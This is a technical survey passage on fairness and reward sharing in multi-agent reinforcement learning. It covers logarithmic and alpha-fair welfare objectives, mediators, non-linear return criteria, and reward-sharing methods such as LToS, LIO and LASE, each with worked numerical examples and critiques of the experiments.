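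Xu and colleagues subtract the lowest possible payoff before taking logarithms in their general definition, but use the unadjusted payoffs in their theorem. In the example, subtracting 1 would leave a lone cooperator with a payoff of 0, whose logarithm is minus infinity. Any positive amount of altruism would then make cooperation stable, but no amount would induce a player to switch to cooperation while the other keeps defecting.

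### The learning rule

In a Markov game, expected returns take the place of payoffs. For each starting state s_0, agent i tries to raise

log V_i(s_0) + a · Σ_{j≠i} log V_j(s_0)

averaged over the starting states. Because the logarithm comes before the average, the agents have to be fair from each starting position. Suppose that agent 1 earns 9 and agent 2 earns 1 from one position, and the reverse from another that is equally likely. Both earn 5 on average, but this objective prefers a policy that gives each of them 4 every time.

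Training proceeds as follows:

1. The agents play with their current policies and record everyone's rewards.
2. The algorithm calculates each agent j's advantage at every step, as DRIVE does, using a neural network that estimates the agent's future return.
3. It divides agent j's advantage by V_j(s_0), the return that agent j expected at the start of the episode.
4. Agent i adds up these scaled advantages, with a weight of 1 on its own and a on each of the others. If the result is positive, it makes the action it took more likely, and if negative, less likely.

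This is the gradient rule with weights of 1/V_j. The weights stay the same throughout an episode, so the agents do not weight one another's rewards differently when the river is dirty.

Xu and colleagues built two algorithms on this rule. Fair MAA2C applies it directly. Fair MAPPO replaces the usual advantages in PPO, a common learning method that limits how much a policy can change in one update, with the scaled ones. They acknowledge that the usual justification for PPO does not cover this substitution.

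### More apples and less inequality in Cleanup

The researchers tested both algorithms with seven agents in Guo and colleagues' version of Cleanup. Each agent had its own neural networks and saw only an 11-by-11 window of the map. The researchers limited episodes to 100 steps to give agents starting near the apples an advantage over those starting near the river.

In the main comparison, all agents were fully altruistic (a = 1) and learned with MAPPO. With the sum of logarithms, the group ate about 120 apples per episode by the end of training, and all seven agents ate similar amounts. With the ordinary sum, the group ate about 40, and only two agents learned to harvest while the others cleaned or did nothing. The Gini coefficient in that case was close to 0.8, an equality score of about 0.2.

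Surprisingly, the agents trained with the logarithm collected more apples in total than the agents trained to maximize total reward. If both groups had learned perfectly, the second group would have collected at least as many apples as the first. The difference must come from how easy each objective is to learn.

Xu and colleagues attribute it to the credit assignment problem that comes with a team reward. Logarithms could help because they weight each agent's rewards by the inverse of its expected return. An agent that expects a return of 1 while its six teammates expect 9 each gives its own apples a weight of 1 and each teammate's a weight of 1/9, so it learns mostly from its own harvest. Once all returns are equal, the weights are equal too, and a fully altruistic agent again learns equally from everyone's apples.

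That may be why full altruism was the worst setting for the logarithmic objective. With Fair MAPPO, an altruism level of 0.7 gave the most apples of the levels tried, and 1 gave the fewest apples and the highest inequality. The harvest also dropped at 0.2, since the agents had less reason to coordinate their cleaning. Inequality was low throughout, with Gini coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2. Fair MAA2C did best at 0.5, but its results swung so much during training that they are hard to interpret.

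These results are encouraging but fragile. The agents trained for only 300,000 time steps, compared with 340 million in Tilbury and Radke's Cleanup experiments. The published curves show the range within a moving window of 50 runs, which gives little indication of whether retraining from scratch would produce the same result. The researchers also have no proof that their algorithms converge to an equilibrium.

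Cleanup may also have been too easy in this setup. Under the standard rules of Guo and colleagues, the river stays clean for the first 50 steps, which would be half of each episode. Xu and colleagues note that apples grew back too quickly for seven agents to make them scarce. They propose testing more agents with slower regrowth.

The largest doubt is whether a logarithmic mixture beats a well-tuned linear one. Xu and colleagues varied the altruism level for logarithms but did not report the same test for ordinary sums, so their experiment does not show that it does. The missing test matters because partial sharing did much better than the team reward in Cleanup in the experiments of Guo and colleagues.

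### A stronger baseline

The same group later tested the logarithm against better training methods. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a family of welfare functions that includes three of the four above. Each agent contributes

U_α(x) = x^(1−α)/(1 − α), or log x if α = 1

where x is its expected return plus a small positive constant ν. Here α sets the degree of fairness, not altruism, and all agents share the same objective. At α = 0 it is the sum, at α = 1 the sum of logarithms, and as α grows it approaches the minimum.

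The weight on agent j is 1/(ν + V_j)^α. If the returns are 9 and 1 and ν is negligible, the poorer agent's weight is 3 times the richer one's at α = 0.5, 9 times at α = 1 and 27 times at α = 1.5. At α = 0.5, returns of 9 and 1 give the same welfare as 4 and 4, because √9 + √1 = √4 + √4. The constant ν keeps the weights finite when an agent earns nothing, but it also shifts the zero point, so with ν = 1 the ratio of the weights at α = 1 falls from 9 to 5.

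In this method, the agents update their policies one at a time in random order, and each accounts for the changes earlier agents just made. A limit on the size of each update keeps the estimates reliable. For an idealised version, the researchers prove that welfare never falls between rounds and that the policies approach Nash equilibria of the shared objective.

An equilibrium here means only that no agent can raise the group's welfare by changing its policy alone, so this guarantee does not rule out poor outcomes. For example, if apples grow only when three agents clean, a group in which nobody cleans can be in equilibrium. The proof also requires positive rewards and agents that see the full state, but agents in Cleanup see only part of it.

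The experiments covered Cleanup and Harvest, with α set to 0.5, 1 and 1.5. They compared two versions of the method, α-fair HATRPO and α-fair HAPPO, with the original HATRPO and HAPPO, which maximized the sum.

- In Harvest, the fair versions seemed to collect slightly more apples than the originals and shared them more equally.
- In Cleanup, higher values of α again led to more equal returns, but the advantage in total apples was minimal.
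- The older Fair MAPPO held up well. It matched α-fair HATRPO in Harvest and appeared to do better than both new methods in Cleanup.

The threefold lead from the first paper almost disappeared when a stronger learning algorithm optimized the sum, which suggests that most of that lead came from a weak baseline. The gain in equality remained, so it is the better-supported benefit of the logarithm.

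Training became unstable when α was above 1, and the performance of α-fair HAPPO dropped sharply in Cleanup at 1.5. Smaller updates helped only partly. With such steep weights, agents that are doing well have almost no weight in the objective, and the whole group learns mainly from the rewards of its worst member. If that agent is stuck or fails to explore, everyone receives a poor training signal. In the extreme case, the objective is the minimum return, which may be what a designer wants but discards most of the information that agents could learn from.

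Any non-linear function of the returns is also difficult to optimize because its value is not a sum of rewards over time, and standard algorithms assume that the objective is such a sum.

### Fairness through a mediator

The methods above require every agent to adopt the welfare function as its own objective. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dodwadmath and Maghsudi, 2025) leaves the agents selfish and gives the welfare function to a separate learner, the mediator. The mediator influences the agents mainly by choosing the leader, which acts first in each round. The other agents then respond with whatever is best for them at that moment.

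One example is a couple choosing between a film and a ballet. Each enjoys an outing only if both go, but the film is worth 2 to one of them and 1 to the other, and the ballet is the reverse. Whoever leads picks their favourite. If the same person always leads, that person gets twice as much as the other. Taking turns makes the smaller of their two totals as large as possible.

The mediator estimates a list of future returns, one for each agent, for every possible choice of leader. It then picks the leader for whom the lowest number in the list is highest. Alone, this would only select the least harmful of several selfish leaders. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi add two incentives:

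- **A record of past rewards.** The mediator takes into account what each agent has earned so far in the episode. It can therefore pass over an agent that has enriched itself and choose one that has led fairly. Since leading is profitable, a selfish agent has a reason to behave.
- **A threat at the end.** In the last round there is no future leadership to lose, so the mediator can move reward between agents to punish an unfair leader. These transfers add up to zero, and the mediator makes none if the leader has behaved well.

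They tested the method on four-round versions of the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, with two and four players. In their chicken game, a selfish leader gets 7 and a follower 2, while a leader that brakes gives everyone 6. Two selfish players that take turns leading would each collect 18 over four rounds, compared with 24 if the leader always braked. With the mediator, the worst-off agent's return was as high as possible in chicken and close to that in the prisoner's dilemma. A fixed leader, strict alternation and voting all did worse.

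In a grid game, a leader chose between a resource worth 5 to itself and 1 to its follower, and another worth 4 to each. When one agent had no selfish option, the mediator only had to pick that agent as leader, and the incentives made little difference to the final result. When both agents had a selfish option, only the full method reliably led them to the fair resource.

The tests provide little evidence about the choice of welfare function. In the grid game, the fair resource also has the higher total, 8 instead of 6, and the same is true of braking in chicken and cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma. A mediator that maximized the sum would therefore favor the same actions from its leaders. Using the minimum affects only how leadership rotates, for example in the prisoner's dilemma, where a cooperating leader gets 2 and its follower gets 1. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi write that other fairness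 measures could replace the minimum, but they tested only the minimum.

The proof of convergence assumes full knowledge of the game and an advantage to leading. It also assumes that in every state each agent has exactly one action that best improves its chances of leading again. If followers had the advantage, future leadership would no longer be a reward for good behaviour.

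## Learning when the objective does not add up over time

Dodwadmath and Maghsudi's mediator has to track what each agent has earned so far. Many learners that maximise a non-linear function of the returns also need this information, because the best next action can depend on how much reward each agent already has. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms ignore past rewards, which is safe only when the objective is a sum.

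### Why past rewards usually don't matter

These algorithms rest on the Bellman equation, which defines the best achievable value of a state s:

V(s) = max_a { r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)] }

Here s′ is the next state and E is the average over possible outcomes. The value of a state is the reward for the best action plus the discounted value of the next state. Earlier rewards don't appear because they would add the same amount to every option.

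This logic fails when the objective is a product of returns. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, Peng, Tian and Fain (2025) compare two plans for the rest of an episode. One plan earns two users 1 each, and the other earns them 10 and 0. If neither user has anything yet, the products are 1 and 0, so the even plan is better. But if the users already have 0 and 10, the even plan gives final returns of (1, 11) and the uneven plan gives (10, 10). The products are then 11 and 100, so the uneven plan is better.

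In another of their examples, a taxi serves neighbourhoods A and B. It starts in A with three time steps left, and in each step it can either complete a ride where it is or drive to the other neighbourhood. It can therefore complete three rides in A, one in each neighbourhood, or two in B. Only one ride in each gives a positive product of the two ride counts, and no weighted sum selects that option. With a weight of w on A and 1 − w on B, one ride in each scores 1. To beat three rides in A, w must be below 1/3, and to beat two rides in B, it must be above 1/2. To complete one ride in each, the taxi also has to take a ride in its first step in A and drive to B in its second, so it can't follow a fixed rule based on location alone.

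Much of this research concerns a single controller that serves several users. A team of agents that trains centrally on one welfare function can use the same methods, with each agent's reward in place of a user's.

### The same product at three levels

Designers can apply a non-linear function to the rewards at each step, to the returns of each episode, or to the expected returns. The table shows how much this choice matters when the function is the product of two agents' rewards and there is no discounting.

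| Behaviour | Sum of the products at each step | Expected product of the returns | Product of the expected returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents take turns, earning (1, 0) and then (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A fair coin decides between (2, 0) and (0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A step-wise product gives no credit for taking turns, a problem that inequity aversion avoids by smoothing rewards over time. The product of the expected returns, by contrast, gives the coin toss the highest possible score, even though the toss leaves one agent with nothing in every episode.

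The last two columns illustrate the two criteria researchers use for non-linear objectives. Expected welfare, or expected scalarised returns (ESR), scores the returns of each episode and then averages the scores. The welfare of expected returns, or scalarised expected returns (SER), averages the returns over episodes and then scores the averages.

For a concave welfare function, such as the sum of logarithms, expected welfare is never higher than the welfare of expected returns. The product is not concave and can break this rule. If a fair coin toss gives two agents returns of either (2, 2) or (0, 0), the expected product is 2, while the product of the expected returns is 1. With the sum of logarithms, the expected welfare of the same toss is minus infinity. The two functions rank outcomes identically when no chance is involved, but they can rank gambles differently by expected welfare.

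### Which criterion is fair?

Peng and colleagues argue that the welfare of expected returns makes sense for decisions that repeat, but doesn't optimise the outcome of any particular episode. Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024) draw the same distinction in *Learning in Multi-Objective Public Goods Games with Non-Linear Utilities*. For example, if two delivery robots share a charger every day, one robot can make up for a bad day later. But if two towns toss a coin for a single shipment of medicine, the losing town gets no second chance, so expected welfare is the better criterion.

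Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*. They write that expected welfare "cannot theoretically ensure fairness" and that the welfare of expected returns is needed instead. They may have in mind cases like a single indivisible item that is worth 1 to either of two agents. Suppose the welfare function is the generalized Gini function, with a weight of 0.7 on the lower return and 0.3 on the higher. Welfare is 0.3 whoever gets the item, so expected welfare is 0.3 whether the item always goes to agent 1 or a fair coin toss decides. The welfare of expected returns is 0.3 if agent 1 always gets the item, but 0.5 with the coin toss.

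Expected welfare can therefore miss the value of equal chances, and the welfare of expected returns can miss unequal outcomes, so neither criterion suits every purpose.

Siddique and colleagues also end up optimising expected welfare, the criterion they reject. At each step, their method rewards the learner with the increase in the welfare of the rewards accumulated so far. These increases add up to the final welfare minus the initial welfare, and they prove that the average total is expected welfare minus a constant. They treat this as equivalent to the welfare of expected returns, which is true if the returns are the same in every episode but not in general. Because the Gini function is concave, the method still raises a lower bound on the welfare of expected returns, which is the objective they want.

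### Adding accumulated rewards to the state

Rewarding the learner for increases in welfare is useful because these rewards add up over time, as standard algorithms require. If two agents take turns receiving a reward of 1, the product of their accumulated rewards is 0 after the first step and 1 after the second, so the learner receives 0 and then 1. Multiplying the agents' rewards at each step would give it 0 both times. To predict what it will receive, the learner has to observe the agents' accumulated rewards as part of the state.

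Peng and colleagues build the same information into the Bellman equation. Let R be the list of rewards accumulated so far, t the number of steps left and T the length of the episode. The best expected welfare is then

V(s, R, t) = max_a E[V(s′, R + γ^(T−t) · r(s, a), t − 1)]

with V(s, R, 0) = W(R) at the end. The welfare function W appears only in the last step, when all the rewards are in.

Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the episode and rounds accumulated rewards down to multiples of a small number α, so that the table of values stays finite. If W is smooth enough, a sufficiently small α guarantees a result within any chosen distance of the optimum. The running time is proportional to (T/α)^d, where d is the number of reward streams. With whole-number rounding and 100 steps, two agents have about 10,000 combinations of accumulated rewards for each state, and seven agents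 have about 10^14. The basic algorithm also needs a model of the environment. An extended version learns the model by exploring, but its running time is still exponential in d.

Peng and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated taxi with two to five queues of passengers. With two queues, it scored 7.6 on the geometric mean of the queues' rewards, compared with 6.4 for the best alternative. With five queues, it scored 2.3 against 1.2. Maximizing a sum with equal weights scored 0 in both cases because it always left at least one queue with nothing. When the objective was the minimum of the queues' rewards, the algorithm scored 3.0 with two queues, lower than the 4.1 scored by a simple scheme that gave each queue an equal block of time. The experiments used coarser rounding than the guarantee requires, which may explain the lower score.

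### How much does a learner need to remember?

Fairness may matter during an episode as well as at the end. In *Remembering to Be Fair*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023) compare two ways to deliver 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. One plan sends 20,000 a month to country A for two months and then does the same for country B. The other sends 10,000 a month to each. Both plans give each country 40,000 doses, but under the first plan country B waits two months for its first dose. A designer can therefore score fairness at every step, at regular intervals or after certain events, and add up the scores.

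Alamdari and colleagues prove when a finite memory is enough for this. The measure of how well each person is doing must take only finitely many values, and a machine with a fixed number of internal states must be able to compute the current value by reading the history one step at a time. A record of whose turn it is meets these conditions, but a count of everything each person has received does not unless the episode has a fixed length.

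Memory also slows learning, because the agent meets each state with many different histories. Alamdari and colleagues' algorithm, FairQCM, addresses this by reusing each experience with other possible histories. Suppose a shop gives a doughnut to customer 3 when the customers' tallies are 4, 2 and 1. FairQCM learns from the actual result and from what the result would have been with tallies of 0, 5 and 3. This works because the tallies affect the score but not what happens in the shop. In tests with five customers and in a simulated bank that lent to two groups, FairQCM achieved fairer results than learners that had the same kind of memory but used only real experience. FairQCM would need changes for independent learners that all see the tallies, because different tallies would change what the other agents do.

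Tallies also get larger as episodes get longer. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, trained an allocator that gave two items per step to a group of ten agents, two of whom always valued the items highly. With complete tallies, it learned to be fair in episodes of up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps it did no better than an allocator with no memory.

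They solve this by letting old rewards fade, as inequity aversion does. At each step, the allocator multiplies its memory of an agent's rewards by a number γ_p below 1 and adds the new reward. If rewards are at most 1 and γ_p is 0.99, the memory never exceeds 100, however long the episode. Allocators with fading memories learned fair policies even in episodes of 10,000 steps. A γ_p of 0.9 was enough when the objective was the product, but 0.99 was necessary when it was the minimum. The minimum changes only when the worst-off agent's total changes, so the learner gets feedback less often.

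However, fading changes the objective. With γ_p = 0.99, a reward loses half its weight after 69 steps, so an agent that got nothing early in a long episode may never be compensated. This is sometimes desirable. For example, if one agent collects rewards alone for ten steps before another arrives, tallies that don't fade could give the newcomer every reward until it catches up.

Siddique and colleagues use accumulated rewards to adjust an agent after training. They leave its original policy unchanged and train a second network to estimate how much each action will add to welfare, given the state and the accumulated rewards. This makes the agent more likely to choose actions with high estimates. In a grid world with four crops, an agent trained on total reward with PPO collected 700, almost all of it from one crop. The adjustment raised the total to 804, but the least harvested crop still contributed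 only 0.03. An agent trained on the Gini function from the start collected only 483 in total, but 52 of that came from its least harvested crop. The adjustment probably can't do much if the agent almost never goes to the other crops under its original policy.

### Shadow rewards

A learner maximising the welfare of expected returns doesn't need a record of the current episode, because this objective depends only on average returns. It can replace the curved objective with a linear approximation at its current policy, improve the policy slightly, then recompute the approximation. The gradient-weight rule for welfare functions in the previous section works this way.

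Zhang, Bedi and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities via Decentralized Shadow Reward Actor-Critic*, extended the idea to objectives that are not functions of returns at all. They start from the occupancy measure λ(s, a), the expected discounted number of times that the agents take action a in state s. An expected return is a weighted sum of these numbers, with the rewards as weights. For any smooth objective F(λ), they define the shadow reward of an action as

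r_F(s, a) = ∂F/∂λ(s, a)

The shadow reward for an action in a given state is how much the objective would rise if the agents took that action in that state slightly more often. For example, if the objective is to explore evenly, rarely visited states have high shadow rewards, which shrink as the agents visit those states more.

In their algorithm, each agent repeats four steps:

1. It estimates its own occupancy measure from recent episodes and calculates its shadow rewards.
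2. It updates a critic, a function that estimates future shadow rewards.
3. It averages its critic's parameters with those of its neighbours.
4. It adjusts its policy to increase the estimated shadow rewards.

The agents can keep their policies and objectives private, but each must see the full state and everyone's actions. Zhang and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a point where small changes bring no improvement, and under stronger conditions to the best policy. The team's objective must be an average of terms that each depend on one agent's own behaviour, so it can't be the minimum of the agents' returns.

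The updates have to be small. Suppose that in the charging example robot 1 currently gets 6 hours and robot 2 gets 4, instead of the ideal 5 each. An extra hour then raises the logarithmic objective more if it goes to robot 2. A learner that fully optimised this approximation would give robot 2 all 10 hours and leave robot 1 with nothing. To reach the even split, it has to recalculate the approximation as the split changes.

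### Learning from fixed data

*FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) addresses the case where a designer has records of past behaviour but can't let agents experiment. It maximises the welfare of expected returns, with a penalty for behaviour that differs too much from the data, because estimates for such behaviour are unreliable. The algorithm learns one weight per objective along with the policy, and at the optimum these weights match those of the gradient-weight rule.

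They give an example with two actions, which earn (1, 4) and (3, 1). The sum of the logarithms of the expected returns is highest if the agent picks the first action with probability 7/12. The expected returns are then 1.83 and 2.75, and the weights are 1/1.83 = 0.55 and 1/2.75 = 0.36. As in the charging example, fixing these weights would create a tie, because both actions would score exactly 2. (Under expected welfare, it would always choose the first action, whose product is 4 instead of 3.)

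The penalty removes this tie. Kim and colleagues prove that, with the penalty in the objective, a weighted sum using the learned weights has the same unique solution as the non-linear function. So a linear mixture would have been enough if the designer had known the weights. The non-linear objective has the advantage of finding them without a search.

In a maze with three goals, the researchers trained policies on 300 episodes of random movement. The policy trained to maximize total reward earned 0.086 and mostly went to the nearest goal. The policy trained with the logarithmic objective earned 0.082 and raised Jain's index, a measure of equality with a maximum of 1, from 0.50 to almost 1. In five simulated robot tasks with two objectives each, FairDICE matched or beat the best results that earlier methods achieved across 30 weightings. FairDICE requires a strictly concave function, which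 excludes thresholds and the minimum, and Kim and colleagues tested it only with a single learner.

### Games without an equilibrium

When several learners have different objectives, the choice of criterion also affects whether a stable outcome exists. Under expected welfare, each agent can apply its function to every possible outcome in advance, which produces an ordinary game. If that game is finite and players can randomise, it always has a Nash equilibrium. *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games With Vectorial Payoffs* (2021) explains that this guarantee fails for the welfare of expected returns, and that the two criteria need not share any equilibria. Researchers noticed this late because, according to *A utility-based analysis of equilibria in multi-objective normal form games* (2020), most earlier theory assumed linear functions.

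The following game has no equilibrium. Two players each choose left or right. If both choose left, agent A earns 1, and if both choose right, agent B earns 1. Player 1 wants to maximize a² + b², where a and b are the expected rewards of A and B, while player 2 wants to avoid a match. If player 2 picks each side half the time, player 1 scores (1/2)² = 0.25 by always choosing the same side, but only (1/4)² + (1/4)² = 0.125 by also picking each side half the time. Player 1 never gains by randomizing, whatever player 2 does. But if player 1 always chooses left, player 2 chooses right, and player 1 then wants to switch. If player 1 maximized expected welfare instead, every match would be worth 1 to player 1, and it would be an equilibrium for both players to pick each side half the time.

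The problem comes from the squared terms, which make extremes better than mixtures. *Convex Markov Games* (2024) describes a class of games that avoids this by requiring each agent's objective to be concave in its own occupancy measure, and *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (2026) gives a new proof that equilibria exist in such games. Xu and colleagues' partly altruistic agents fit this class if they see the full state and their returns stay positive. When the other agents' policies are fixed, every agent's expected return is linear in one agent's occupancy measure, and a sum of logarithms of linear functions is concave. An equilibrium also exists when all agents share one objective, because no agent can improve on the best joint policy by changing only its own policy.

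### Curvature and risk

Under expected welfare, a curved function also changes how an agent treats risk. An agent that maximises the expected logarithm of its own return prefers a guaranteed 4 to a fair coin flip between 1 and 9, although the flip averages 5. In principle, such an agent would respond to the random punishments in Rasmusen's "massacre" contract.

Orzan and colleagues studied curvature in a public goods game. Each player either keeps its coins or invests them, and the game multiplies all investments by f and divides the result equally. A player's objective is

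(return from the common pool)^β + coins kept

Orzan and colleagues call players with β below 1 risk-averse and those with β above 1 risk-seeking. For two players with 4 coins each and f = 1.5, one round is worth the following to a player:

| β | Both invest | Keeps while the other invests | Invests while the other keeps | Both keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 5.7 | 1.7 | 4 |
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
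| 2 | 36 | 13 | 9 | 4 |

With β = 1, this is a prisoner's dilemma. With β = 2, investing is always better, and with β = 0.5, keeping is always better.

The researchers then trained a population of 20 agents, four of which played at a time, with f between 0.5 and 6.5. Agents with β = 0.5 mostly kept their coins, even when f was so high that ordinary selfish agents would invest. With β of 2 or more, agents invested much more than with β = 1. This is not always an improvement, since two players with β = 3 can settle on investing everything even when f is 0.5 and investing destroys half of the coins.

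"Risk" is a misleading name for this effect, because Orzan and colleagues chose the welfare of expected returns, which applies the curve after averaging. A gamble therefore scores the same as receiving its average for certain, and the table involves no chance anyway. The exponent mainly changes how much the common pool counts relative to the coins kept, and the size of that change depends on the units. If the players counted their coins in hundreds, 6 coins would be 0.06, whose square is 0.0036, and players with β = 2 would keep their coins.

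Measuring results by the curved objectives can also hide a loss of coins. For β below 0.5, Orzan and colleagues found a price of anarchy of 1, which normally means that selfish play leaves the group no worse off. But they calculated it from the curved objectives, under which keeping the coins is best. When f is 1.5, the players end up with 4 coins each, when they could have had 6.

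## Mixing weights learned as a function of the state

The weights in D3C and in the logarithmic schemes change only during training and stay fixed within each episode. State-dependent weights keep changing after training because each agent has a rule that maps its current observation to the shares of reward it gives away at that step.

### How LToS works

Yi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Share in Multi-Agent RL*, designed LToS (Learning to Share) for networks such as a city's traffic lights, where each agent communicates only with its neighbours. They assume that an agent's reward depends only on its own action and its neighbours' actions, so it shares reward only with them. At each step, agent i picks a share w_ij for each neighbour j and a share w_ii to keep. It then learns from

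F_i = Σ_j w_ji r_j

where the sum covers agent i and its neighbours. The shares that an agent hands out lie between 0 and 1 and must sum to 1, so the scheme is budget-balanced.

Suppose two junctions have queues of 10 and 4 cars, which give them rewards of −10 and −4. If the first passes 30% of its reward to the second, and the second keeps all of its own, both learn from −7. The total is still −14, but the second junction is now rewarded for helping to clear the first one's queue.

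Each agent has a high-level policy that sets its shares and a low-level policy that acts. They learn together as follows:

1. The agent exchanges observations with its neighbours, and its high-level policy turns them into shares. A softmax makes the shares sum to 1.
2. The agents tell each other their shares. Each agent's low-level policy then picks an action based on its observation and the shares it will receive.
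3. The agents exchange rewards and calculate their mixtures.
4. The low-level policy learns, by a form of Q-learning, to increase the agent's mixed return.
5. Each agent works out how its estimated mixed return would change if each incoming share were slightly larger, and sends these slopes to the neighbours that set the shares. The neighbours adjust their high-level policies to raise the sum of everyone's estimates.

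The high-level policies learn slowly, so that the low-level policies have time to adapt to each change in incentives.

Yi and colleagues prove that, for given low-level policies, a joint high-level policy that maximises the sum of the mixed returns also maximises the group's total reward. This follows from budget balance, which means that sharing never changes the total reward at any step. The high-level policy can therefore raise the sum only by setting shares that lead the low-level policies to act differently.

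The proof assumes that one joint policy sets all the shares and sees the full state. To let each agent learn its own sharing policy, Yi and colleagues treat the agents' sharing decisions as independent, replace the state with local observations and drop the second-order terms of the gradient. They do not prove that the two levels, when trained together, reach the best possible total reward.

### LToS against fixed shares

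In a small test game, two agents stand on either side of the middle of a corridor, with one goal between them and another at each end. An agent gains 1 for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 for each step. Selfish agents both headed for the middle goal, which only one of them could win, and averaged about 0.5. LToS agents quickly learned to walk to opposite ends, which earned each of them nearly 1. Agents that always split their rewards equally learned the same behaviour more slowly.

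The larger tests left more room for shares to vary. In Jungle, 20 agents look for 12 pieces of food. An agent earns 1 for eating and 2 for attacking another agent, and the victim loses 4. Each agent can share reward with the three agents closest to it. In the traffic tests, each agent controls the lights at one junction. The score is the average number of red lights per junction with a car waiting, so lower is better.

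| Test | Same learner without sharing | Fixed shares | LToS | Estimated limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jungle, reward per step | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Traffic, grid of 36 junctions | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Traffic, 33 junctions in Shenzhen | 2.02 | 1.94 | 1.71 | 1.50 |

These are averages over five training runs. LToS also kept its lead in Jungle with anywhere from 10 to 50 agents.

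The agents with fixed shares all kept the same proportion of their reward and divided the rest evenly among their neighbours. Yi and colleagues chose that proportion by a grid search, so the baseline is reasonable. However, LToS's shares not only depend on the state but can also differ from agent to agent and from neighbour to neighbour. And since the low-level policy sees the incoming shares before it acts, they can work as messages between agents. A fixed matrix with a separate entry for each pair of junctions might have captured some of the gain in the traffic experiments, but Yi and colleagues did not test one.

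The traffic grid provides the best hint that the state matters. Most agents kept less of their reward during the two rush hours than at other times, and least during the heavier one. Agents at the edge of the grid also shared differently from those in the middle. The shares respond to traffic, but this alone doesn't show that adjusting them reduces how long cars wait.

In *Dynamic Multi-Agent Reward Sharing*, Tisch (2024) reimplemented LToS and tested it in a game with three agents. One agent is trapped and loses 1 reward per step until each of the other two has stepped on a button, for which each loses 0.1. Agents that learned only from their own rewards never freed the trapped agent. LToS solved the game, but so did agents that learned from the average of all rewards. An extension called PERC, which also gives the high-level policy a compact description of the other agents' behaviour, learned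 slightly faster than LToS and varied less between runs.

### LIO and payments that change how others learn

LToS sets shares for the good of the group. In LIO, each agent pays the others for its own benefit. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, give each agent i a payment network. Its inputs are the agent's observation o_i and the actions of all other agents, a_−i, and its outputs are payments p_ij, one for each other agent, between 0 and a fixed maximum. Agent j learns from

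F_j = r_j + Σ_{i≠j} p_ij(o_i, a_−i)

Ordinary reinforcement learning is a poor way to train this network. A payment helps the giver only after the recipient has learned from it, which usually takes several episodes, while standard algorithms look for the benefits of an action within the same episode. Yang and colleagues therefore train the network through the recipient's learning:

1. The agents play an episode and pay each other.
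2. Each agent updates its policy using its own rewards and the payments it received.
3. The agents play another episode with their new policies.
4. Each giver calculates how slightly different payments would have changed the recipients' updates, and how those changes would have affected its own return in the new episode. It adjusts its payment network to increase this return, minus α times the total it paid.

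One example is the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of −1 for mutual cooperation, −2 for mutual defection, and 0 and −3 when only one player defects. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 whatever the other does. If the other player pays p_C for cooperation and p_D for defection, a learning step makes cooperation more likely whenever p_C − p_D exceeds 1. Each player gains 2 when the other cooperates, so each update to a payment network raises p_C and lowers p_D. Eventually the gap exceeds 1 for both players, and both learn to cooperate.

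Yang and colleagues prove this for exact gradients, but leave out the penalty for giving rewards. They also set α to zero in their experiment with this game, where two LIO agents came close to full cooperation. When a LIO agent played against an ordinary learner, it rewarded the other for cooperating while it defected.

LIO is not budget-balanced, because payments are not deducted from the reward that the giver's policy learns from. The cost appears only in the payment network's objective, weighted by α. In Cleanup, α was 0.0001, so a payment of 1 counted as a cost of 0.0001. Yang and colleagues argue that only the part of the agent that decides on payments should bear the cost. They also found α hard to set. If it is too large, payments fall to zero before the agents learn what payments achieve, and if it is zero, agents may make payments that achieve nothing.

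The basic version needs access to the other agents' policy parameters and learning updates. A decentralised version instead estimates their policies from behaviour, which requires access to their observations, actions and individual rewards, and knowledge that they learn by reinforcement.

In the Escape Room game, an agent earns 10 for leaving through a door that opens only while others pull a lever, and loses 1 for moving to the lever. Two LIO agents came close to the best possible total of 9. Three agents came close to 8 when two of them had to pull the lever. Selfish learners ended with negative totals. Agents that could give each other reward through ordinary actions sometimes succeeded, but their results varied widely between runs.

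In two-agent Cleanup, one LIO agent cleaned while the other ate nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Together they collected nearly as many apples as a central controller trained on the total reward. Yang and colleagues also tested the apple-eater's incentive network with scripted partners. For much of training, it gave clearly more reward for successful cleaning than for firing the cleaning beam and missing. Later it rewarded misses too, probably because its real partner had stopped missing and the network no longer distinguished misses from successes. Incentives can therefore become less accurate in states that the agents have stopped visiting.

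LIO has done worse in other researchers' experiments. Yi and colleagues found that it earned 0.00 per step in Jungle and made cars wait at 7.74 red lights per junction in the traffic grid, ten times as many as the learner without sharing. Altmann and colleagues found that merely rescaling the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma ended its cooperation. Both groups were promoting rival methods and may have tuned LIO less carefully, but Yang and colleagues themselves report that it is sensitive to settings.

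### LASE and gifts for helpful actions

LIO has to model how other agents learn. Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, avoid this with a formula that rewards helpful actions. Their method, LASE, gives agent j the following share of agent i's reward:

w_ij = (Q_i(a) − B_ij) / ((N − 1)(Q_max − Q_min))

Here N is the number of agents, and Q_i(a) is agent i's estimate of its own future return after everyone's actions a. B_ij is the average of this estimate over the actions agent j could have taken, weighted by how likely agent i thought each was. Q_max and Q_min are the estimates for agent j's most and least helpful actions. If the result is negative, LASE sets it to zero. Agent i keeps the rest of its reward, so the scheme is budget-balanced, and each agent learns from the same kind of mixture as in LToS.

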